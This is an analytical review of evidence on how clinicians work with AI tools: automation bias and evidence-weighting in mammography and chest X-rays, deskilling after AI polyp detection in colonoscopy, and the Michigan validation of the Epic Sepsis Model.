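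The size of the effect in practice is also uncertain. The experiment was small, with ten readers and 14 missed cancers, and the team called it a pilot. Two-thirds of the women in the test set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in screening. The vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more when disease is rare, and a reader in a real programme might therefore miss more of these cancers even without AI. But the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. Readers who noticed this had reason to distrust it, and they might follow a more reliable tool more readily. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer less often in examinations that the AI rated normal if they could see the rating, which hints that the effect also occurs in routine screening.

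Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should set thresholds so that the software misses fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. A lower threshold produces more marks, so only a more accurate model could miss fewer cancers without adding marks.

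### Why readers can still do better on average

Suppose the software marks 80% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on the 20% it misses. This lowers overall sensitivity by 6.4 points. An 8-point gain in sensitivity on the marked cancers would offset that loss, so the software can still be beneficial overall even if its misses strongly bias readers.

In an eye-tracking study from Radboud in the Netherlands, 12 breast radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms with and without AI (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 2025). Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer. Overall, the radiologists' average AUROC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but chance could explain either change. The AUROC can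 show an improvement that a single cut-off for recall misses, because it uses the readers' whole range of suspicion.

With AI, the Radboud readers spent 5.4 seconds looking at the tumour region, up from 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, while Taib and colleagues interpret reduced looking as a sign of automation bias. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, in which readers give more attention to the places the software marks and less to everywhere else. This helps when the software has marked the tumour, but makes an unmarked tumour easier to miss.

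A large American study published a week after the Nottingham paper also found better results. A team led by Matthew McCabe, a data scientist at the vendor DeepHealth, compared screening before and after 109 imaging sites adopted the company's AI. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that the 60 general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before and 4.99 after. The 35 breast specialists found 4.76 with AI, which was not significantly different from before. General radiologists also recalled more women, 10.4% compared with 9.06% before. At these adjusted rates, they recalled about ten more healthy women for each additional cancer found.

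Specialists may have found some of the extra cancers attributed to general radiologists, because the new workflow included a "Safeguard Review". If a radiologist decided against recall but the AI flagged the examination as suspicious, an expert also looked at it (Axente, 2026, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*). The figures therefore don't show that general radiologists learned to read like specialists. The study was also not randomised. It compared September 2021 to May 2022 with August to December 2022, according to the company's conference abstract, *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance*. The investigators adjusted for differences in patients and radiologists, but had no data on interval cancers.

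Pesapane compared the Nottingham and American results and argued that the human reader explains the difference between them. A simpler explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Taib and colleagues looked separately at the cases the AI got wrong, while McCabe's team averaged over all cases and gave some of the radiologists' negative readings a second review.

### AI alone, radiologist alone and both together

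The most detailed evidence on whether radiologists improve on the AI comes from chest X-rays. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists and gave them cases from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of several conditions. The main results cover two broad findings: abnormal whiteness in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

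Radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with no other information, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. For each finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then again with it. The second and third versions show how seeing the AI's answer changes a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray.

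Most chest findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer. Accuracy here means agreement with those specialists, who could all be wrong. The specialists saw the clinical history but the AI did not, so the standard slightly favours the radiologists.

On its own, the AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and outperformed 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' unaided probabilities with the AI's reached 0.88, which shows that the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Part of that information was the clinical history, which shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the correct answers by 4% when they received it.

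Giving radiologists the AI's probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their answers moved 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. AI helped when it gave a finding a very low probability, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when it gave a mid-range probability, and when the radiologist was already confident without AI that the finding was absent.

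In cases the AI rated very unlikely to have the finding, its output improved radiologists' readings, but the AI alone was still more accurate than radiologists who had seen that output. Radiologists added most in cases where the AI was unsure, and they read those cases better without seeing its answer.

### How radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is easiest to state in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that evidence is in patients with the condition than in patients without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and the investigators put a weight on each part:

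log odds after seeing the AI = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × log of the radiologist's own odds

An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own judgement. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own judgement. The investigators call this underweighting of the AI's evidence automation neglect.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an opacity, or odds of 0.25, and the AI's answer has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the two judgements were independent, an ideal reader would multiply the odds by 9 to get 2.25, or a 69% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at only 34%.

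Underweighting the AI's evidence can't by itself explain why AI made some readings worse. A radiologist who adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but too little, still ends up closer to the right answer than if she hadn't adjusted it. For the AI to make her reading worse, she must also make the mistake of treating its evidence as independent of her own.

If the radiologist and the AI are both reacting to the same faint shadow on an X-ray, the AI's answer mostly repeats what she already knows. Its additional likelihood ratio may then be 1.2 rather than 9, and an ideal reader would raise her estimate only from 20% to 23%. A radiologist who goes to 34% has given the AI less weight than a ratio of 9 would justify, but has still moved too far because she has counted the shadow twice.

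If she ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own, she can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of all patients have an opacity and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance of having one. Taken on its own, the 30% is evidence for an opacity, so she raises her estimate. But if the AI usually gives 60% when a shadow looks this suspicious to her, 30% is lower than expected, and she should lower her estimate.

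Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ignoring the overlap led radiologists to update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and the AI increased their error in these. In another 25.1%, they updated in the right direction and by no more than they should have, and their error fell substantially. In the remaining 52.4%, they updated in the right direction but possibly by too much, and their error rose slightly. Weighted by frequency, the three effects add up to almost zero, which matches the average result.

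A model with both errors fitted the data much better than one with underweighting alone. The model simplifies how people think, and the investigators had not preregistered this part of the analysis. But the raw comparisons also show harm from uncertain AI answers, and an ideal reader would have avoided that harm.

Radiologists seemed to trust the AI too much in mammography, but this is compatible with their giving it only a little weight. Experiments such as Dratsch's single out cases where the AI is wrong, and a reader who gives it a little weight will still follow it into error in those cases. The test sets also differ in what the AI shows, since radiologists can combine a chest X-ray probability with their own estimate, while the absence of a mark on a mammogram can stop them from considering a region further.

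### Which radiologists benefit

Only 48% of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment became more accurate with AI. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* describes a further analysis of the data, covering 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. Pranav Rajpurkar, co-senior author of the analysis, said that some radiologists "are helped while others are hurt by it". Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would gain.

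Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI. They falsely appear to when analysts use the same readings to measure both skill and improvement, because a radiologist who has an unlucky run of unaided readings looks weak and will probably do better on her next readings with or without AI. When the analysts measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the link between the two was no longer significant.

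The size of the AI's error mattered more. Answers close to the truth helped slightly, but answers far from it did much more harm per reading, so radiologists could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones. Unlike in the Nottingham experiment, answers that were too high did more harm than answers that were too low, possibly because the chest X-ray tool always showed a number, even for a healthy patient.

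Agarwal and colleagues report that Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better benefited more from AI. This makes sense, since a radiologist who doesn't know how often she is right can't tell when to defer to the AI.

### Dividing the cases

If radiologists combine the AI's answers with their own readings badly, a hospital could let the AI decide some cases and radiologists decide the others. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for airspace opacity, using the AI's probability to assign each X-ray to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer. They assumed that each reading by a radiologist cost $10 and that the AI was free.

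The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If that cost is less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. At much higher costs, which are more realistic, radiologists should be involved in up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. The division with the fewest costly errors was more accurate than having unaided radiologists read every X-ray, and it saved $4.90 of the $10 cost per case.

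The same calculation for ideal readers assigns many more cases to radiologists working with AI. Having radiologists and AI work separately might therefore no longer be the best arrangement if radiologists stopped making these errors.

The calculation deals with one finding at a time, but a hospital radiologist who checks an X-ray for an opacity may also notice a fracture or a tumour. Removing the easy cases might also change how she reads the rest, an effect that Agarwal and colleagues leave to future work.

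*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining two parties' probability estimates will do worse than the less accurate party in some settings, unless it in effect always follows the same party and lets the other intervene only in obvious cases. Combinations can still be useful, but the theorem means that a hospital needs to know how its radiologists' errors overlap with the AI's before it can rely on one.

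*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models how much a worker trusts the AI and how aware she is that its evidence overlaps with her own. Depending on the AI's ability and the amount of overlap, the worker and AI together outperform either alone, the worker does worse with the AI, or automation is best. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) applies a method for assigning cases to 4,770 readings from the chest X-ray experiment, with a penalty for each consultation with a radiologist. It uses only readings made without clinical history, which improved radiologists' accuracy when they had it.

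### Remedies for automation bias

#### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading first, and calls this the cheapest protection available. An experiment he led, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, offers little support for this advice. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. Without telling them, the investigators shifted the AI's recommended category by one step in 30% of cases.

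When the AI's answer appeared first, readers followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they had to read the mammogram first, they changed a correct reading to match the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The first figure may include readings that would have been wrong anyway, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that reading first gives much protection.

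The chest X-ray results are consistent with this. The estimates of how radiologists weigh the AI's evidence include radiologists who had already judged the same X-ray without AI, so committing to an answer first did not teach them to combine the evidence properly. Reading the image before seeing the AI's answer may still help with cancers the AI leaves unmarked, which a reader could miss by not searching carefully. It also leaves a record of the reader's initial judgment, as PRAIM's safety net does.

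#### Showing how confident the AI is

Dratsch told RSNA that displaying the probability of each output might reduce the bias. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists had that information and gained nothing on average. They did worst when the displayed probability showed that the AI was unsure, which should have prompted them to rely on their own judgement. Readers in Nottingham also saw a score for each region the AI marked, but tumours it didn't mark had no score to alert them.

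A stricter approach, called selective prediction, is to hide the AI's answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. In screening, the added false negatives could outweigh the benefit, because a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm.

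#### Explaining the answer

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, worked best in Pesapane's experiment. They cut the share of readings that followed a wrong recommendation from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI's answer came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. Among the least experienced readers, who benefited most, the share fell from 41.7% to 20.0% when the AI's answer came first.

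Pesapane has also warned that a confident algorithm can "make an error more persuasive", and he tells trainees that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing. This is plausible, because a coloured patch on a mammogram can seem to justify the assessment even if the tissue under it is harmless. But it is his opinion, and his own experiment found the opposite effect on average. In Dratsch's experiment, the software could display a heatmap with its suggestions and radiologists still made errors, but the experiment did not compare readings with and without heatmaps.

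We have good reason to doubt that heatmaps would halve the bias in practice. Readers always saw them in the last round, when they were viewing the same mammograms for the third time. The investigators had also created the errors by altering the AI's recommendation. If the heatmaps still reflected the model's original assessment, readers may have noticed from them that something was wrong with the altered category. With a real error, the heatmap would come from the same mistaken model and might match the wrong category.

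#### Training and accountability

The chest X-ray experiment gave radiologists fairly thorough training. They received written instructions and a video, learned how the AI had performed against other radiologists, and studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's output. They had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start. Afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. The radiologists still gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap with their own judgement.

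Practice with feedback might work better. A radiologist could compare her unaided answer, the AI's answer and the eventual diagnosis over many cases, and learn where each tends to be wrong. Pesapane's team recommends teaching from these disagreements, and Pesapane suggests that radiologists write a line each time they overrule the AI. No trial has tested either proposal yet. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna asked for particular care with residents, who could absorb the bias while learning to read images.

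Dratsch also proposed making users feel accountable for their decisions. In the closest test of this idea, Agarwal and colleagues offered a random subset of radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy. The bonus did not significantly change the effect of AI. It is a poor substitute for responsibility towards a patient, but the result suggests that lack of effort was not the main problem.

Ordinary use does change how radiologists respond to AI, though not always clearly for the better. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in an American hospital system as it introduced AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all. Monthly volumes per radiologist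 nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned to recognise good flags or that they had stopped checking them as carefully. The follow-up scans don't show which explanation is right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologists and the AI. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have cleared a real clot. A hospital training its staff on such disagreements would first have to find out which had happened in each case.

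## AI polyp detection in colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

Long use of AI may also make radiologists worse at reading scans without it, which is usually called deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a US survey in which 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The main clinical evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where doctors' unaided performance has a standard measure and the AI is easy to switch off.

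### A box on live video

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while checking the lining for growths called polyps, which she can remove during the same procedure. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. She has a few seconds to dismiss the box or stop for a closer look before the camera moves on. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, says the final decision to remove a polyp is hers. In ASGBI's *The AI in the room*, a surgeon recalls being briefly irritated the first time the software boxed a flat lesion the surgeon had just passed over.

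The endoscopist and the software can each detect polyps that the other misses. But the software can only mark what the camera shows, so if the endoscopist doesn't flatten a fold in the bowel wall, both will miss any polyp behind it.

The main targets are adenomas, benign polyps that can turn into cancer over many years, though most never do. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It is used as a proxy for cancers prevented, which would take years to count, because patients of endoscopists with higher rates later have fewer bowel cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter from Oxford researchers, suggests that the rate probably reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the lining. A doctor who finds many small adenomas has probably looked everywhere and is less likely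 to have missed a dangerous one.

If a higher adenoma detection rate is linked to fewer cancers because it reflects more thorough inspection, AI could weaken that link. Software that draws boxes around tiny adenomas already on the screen raises the detection rate without making anyone inspect more of the bowel.

### More adenomas, mostly small ones

Randomised trials consistently show that endoscopists find adenomas in more patients when they use AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) summarises 44 of these trials, with more than 30,000 patients, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. With AI, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. In trials where each patient was examined twice, the first examination missed 35.3% of adenomas without AI and 16.1%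 with it, according to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*.

Small adenomas account for most of the gain. With AI, endoscopists found 0.22 more adenomas per colonoscopy, but only 0.01 more advanced adenomas, which are large or look closer to cancer under the microscope. Roughly one in 20 of the extra adenomas was advanced, compared with nearly one in five of those found without AI. Endoscopists using AI also found polyps that can't become cancer in more patients (34.0%, compared with 28.8% without it), and removing those polyps doesn't benefit the patient.

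Doctors who already find many adenomas may gain little from AI. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people at Taiwanese centres with high detection rates. The adenoma detection rate with AI was non-inferior to the rate without it, and was significantly higher only in an exploratory subgroup of people who had tested positive for blood in the stool. That rise came mainly from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up colonoscopies.

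### Four guideline bodies and one body of evidence

The guidelines differ on whether this justifies routine use. In December 2024, the ESGE panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour of AI in screening and in surveillance of people who have had polyps. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) makes a weak recommendation against routine use. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation, citing "very low certainty of evidence" and a close trade-off, according to Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance; ‘close tradeoff’ of cost/benefit* (2025). NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) allows the NHS to use six products while it gathers more evidence.

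The European and BMJ panels used the same 44 trials and the same computer model. For every 10,000 patients, the model predicts 71 bowel cancers over ten years with AI and 82 without it, and 13 deaths instead of 15. With AI, 635 more patients would need surveillance colonoscopies, about 58 for each cancer avoided. The European majority thought most well-informed patients would accept the extra surveillance for this benefit, while the BMJ panel thought most would not. Neither panel had studies of patients' views on AI, so both were guessing about patients' preferences.

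Even the estimate of 11 avoided cancers is uncertain. The model takes the link between detection rates and later cancers from data on individual doctors and assumes it still holds when AI raises detection rates. The Oxford letter questions this assumption. If the extra adenomas are mostly tiny ones that would never have become cancer, the model overstates the benefit and most of the surveillance results from overdiagnosis.

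More direct evidence is limited. In a 2026 conference abstract reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11% of patients had a bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before. Much besides AI may have changed between the two periods. The abstract also gives advanced adenoma detection rates of 0.13% and 0.19%, whereas the trials found advanced growths in more than 11% of patients, so the abstract's records probably missed most of these growths. The large ACCEPT trial should provide a better answer, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, but hasn't yet reported on cancers or deaths.

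### Unaided detection at four Polish centres

The deskilling evidence came from four Polish centres that took part in ACCEPT and introduced the ENDO-AID system in late 2021 (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The system then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so endoscopists worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

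The investigators compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had on average nearly 28 years' experience. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The table gives the rates by centre, with the later counts calculated from the published totals.

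| | Before AI | After AI, on days without it |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |
| All | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) |

A commentary published with the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, as Healthcare in Europe (2025) reports.

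### Other reasons the rate could have fallen

Changes in the patients could also explain the lower detection rate. Patients examined after AI was introduced included more men, which should have raised the rate, and were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms barely changed the odds ratio for finding an adenoma, from 0.70 to 0.69. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the adjustment could not account for every difference between the patients.

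The centres' work also changed mid-study, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried endoscopists find fewer adenomas, and the investigators had no data on how long each inspection took. The total workload probably rose less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did, because some of the new examinations replaced screening ones.

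After AI was introduced, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 colonoscopies they did with it, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. In the trials pooled in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, ENDO-AID raised the detection rate by 26%, which would have meant about 36% here. Chance could explain the drop from 28.4% to 25.3%, but hardly a shortfall of ten points from the expected 36%. Something seems to have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. Possible causes include different patients, hurried examinations, or a habit of inspecting the bowel less thoroughly, if doctors carried it into every examination. The figures fit poorly with the simpler idea that doctors did well with AI and did worse only when it was off.

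Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, suggesting that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because endoscopists in the comparison group have already lost skill through using it. That is possible, and it would be a serious flaw in the trials, but their explanation assumes that the before-and-after comparison is sound, which is disputed.

The fall was also concentrated among certain centres and endoscopists. Without Centre 3, the detection rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which is no longer statistically significant. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, who did nearly three-quarters of the examinations. The investigators acknowledge that the centres with the highest starting rates may have returned towards their usual level. However, only four of the 19 endoscopists improved.

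The detection rate for advanced adenomas was about 0.06 per colonoscopy in both periods. It should have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas of every kind, whereas a less attentive doctor would miss small adenomas first. The stable rate therefore slightly favours deskilling, but so few advanced adenomas were found that a fall of a fifth could easily have gone unnoticed.

Even if AI caused the fall, "loss of skill" may be the wrong description. The average endoscopist had done only about 40 AI-assisted colonoscopies in the months analysed, besides those in the introductory period, and it is hard to believe that 28 years of learning was lost so quickly. Reduced attention seems more likely, and attention might recover as quickly as it fell. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* reports that Romańczyk, who co-led the study, said the team couldn't tell whether doctors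 saw less without AI or examined patients differently, and had not tested whether the fall was reversible.

### Replies and later studies

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their effort rather than lost ability. If the software reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist can give less attention to finding them and more to exposing the whole lining. That shift would be beneficial, but nobody has shown that it happened. Levartovsky and Kopylov feared the opposite in another letter, citing an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. The Polish investigators replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses.

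Two other studies found no decline in unaided detection. One of them, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), covers three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Unaided detection held steady among doctors with low starting rates and improved among those with high ones. But the doctors' ordinary learning over those years could have hidden a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the study team included developers of the software.

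The Oxford letter points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the group without AI, and also more large adenomas. It proposes that AI distracts doctors with trivial polyps. The letter rightly rules out chance, but the patients were matched, not randomised. Invasive cancers are usually conspicuous, so a difference between the patients sent to rooms with and without AI seems a more likely cause than doctors using AI overlooking half the cancers.

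*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. In this Norwegian trial, thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with it, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio for after compared with before was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, but three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

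The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when investigators measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after AI is removed, which fits a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. Their outcome also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which a less attentive doctor would probably miss first. No one has repeated the Polish comparison elsewhere, so a temporary drop in detection among doctors who alternate between working with and without AI remains plausible but unconfirmed.

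### What a real decline would do to review

Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, asks whether losing this unaided skill would matter, since new technology has made many old medical skills obsolete. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, answers that AI needs human oversight for as long as it is in use, because its performance changes as the world around it changes. Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* reports both views. Ahmad's is stronger where clinician review is concerned, because a doctor can correct the software's misses only if she can find polyps it hasn't marked.

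Suppose the software marks 80 of every 100 adenomas and the endoscopist spots half of the other 20. Together they find 90. If her unaided detection falls by a fifth, about as much as in Poland, she spots eight of the 20 and they find 88 together. That is still far more than the 65 or so doctors find alone, so neither she nor her hospital would notice anything wrong. The full loss would appear only when the software failed, or when a new camera or an update made it miss more. Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could be a crutch that hides their deficiencies until someone takes it away.

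A decline in unaided skill would also distort comparisons that measure what clinician review adds. Researchers who tested clinicians without AI only after a hospital had adopted it would underestimate how well those clinicians once performed unaided, and so overestimate the AI's contribution. They would need to measure unaided performance before the hospital adopts AI.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish centres already had the AI off for nearly half of their examinations, and the fall in detection appeared in those examinations. If the fall was real, regular practice with the AI off is not enough to prevent it, at least without some deliberate training. Auditing is more promising, but reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period, and the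 average endoscopist in the Polish study did 34 in the three months after their centre introduced AI.

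## Missed cases and false alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model

A sepsis alert usually reaches a doctor or nurse who is busy with someone else, and checking it means opening a record or walking to a bedside. An endoscopist, by contrast, is already watching the screen when the software draws a box around a polyp. A sepsis alert's value therefore depends largely on how many checks staff must make to find one patient they had overlooked.

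### A score that updates every 15 minutes

The Epic Sepsis Model comes with Epic Systems' electronic record software, which serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model's first version, released in 2018, multiplies items from a patient's record by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. Epic set the weights using about 405,000 past patient encounters at three health systems. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes.

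Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, but each hospital chooses its own. Hospitals also decide who receives the alerts, which may appear to doctors as pop-ups in the record or go to other staff, such as pharmacists.

When the first independent validation of the model appeared in June 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, already used it (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). Epic's information sheet gave the model's AUROC as 0.76 or higher (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*).

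### What 6,971 alerts found in Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They excluded hospitalisations in which staff could have received its alerts, so the results compare the model with clinicians working without it.

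Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 in which sepsis occurred. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% (843 ÷ 2,552) and its positive predictive value was 12% (843 ÷ 6,971). Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis. Flagging the same number of hospitalisations at random would have caught about 460 sepsis cases, slightly more than half as many as the model caught. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

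The figure of eight applies only if staff assess each flagged patient once per hospital stay. According to Healthcare Innovation, if they reassessed a patient every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would make 109 assessments per case. The article's figure for a single alert per patient is 15, nearly twice the eight implied by the counts above.

### The 183 patients whom clinicians had not treated in time

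A true alert adds little if staff are already treating the patient. Wong, Otles and colleagues therefore checked which patients received timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics and 183 did not. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not.

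| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 660 | 183 |
| No alert | about 1,025 | about 684 |

Without any alerts, clinicians treated about 1,685 of the 2,552 patients (66%) in time. If staff had responded promptly to every alert, they could have treated up to 183 more in time, raising the share to 73%. That would have meant responding to 38 alerts for each additional patient.

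The model also flagged only 21% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians did not treat in time, compared with 39% of those they did. The 21% is barely above the 18% of all hospitalisations that it flagged. Late antibiotics don't prove that nobody had suspected sepsis, since a doctor may have been waiting for a test result, but the gap is still a weakness in a tool meant to catch cases that clinicians miss.

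### Epic's reply

Epic cited the 183 patients in its defence. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a company statement that the model exists to identify patients who are harder to recognise, and would probably have found these 183 if it had been running in real time. This is a fair point, since earlier treatment for 183 people in ten months would be worth a good deal of work and it matters little if the model misses patients whom clinicians are already treating, but Epic leaves out the other 6,788 alerts.

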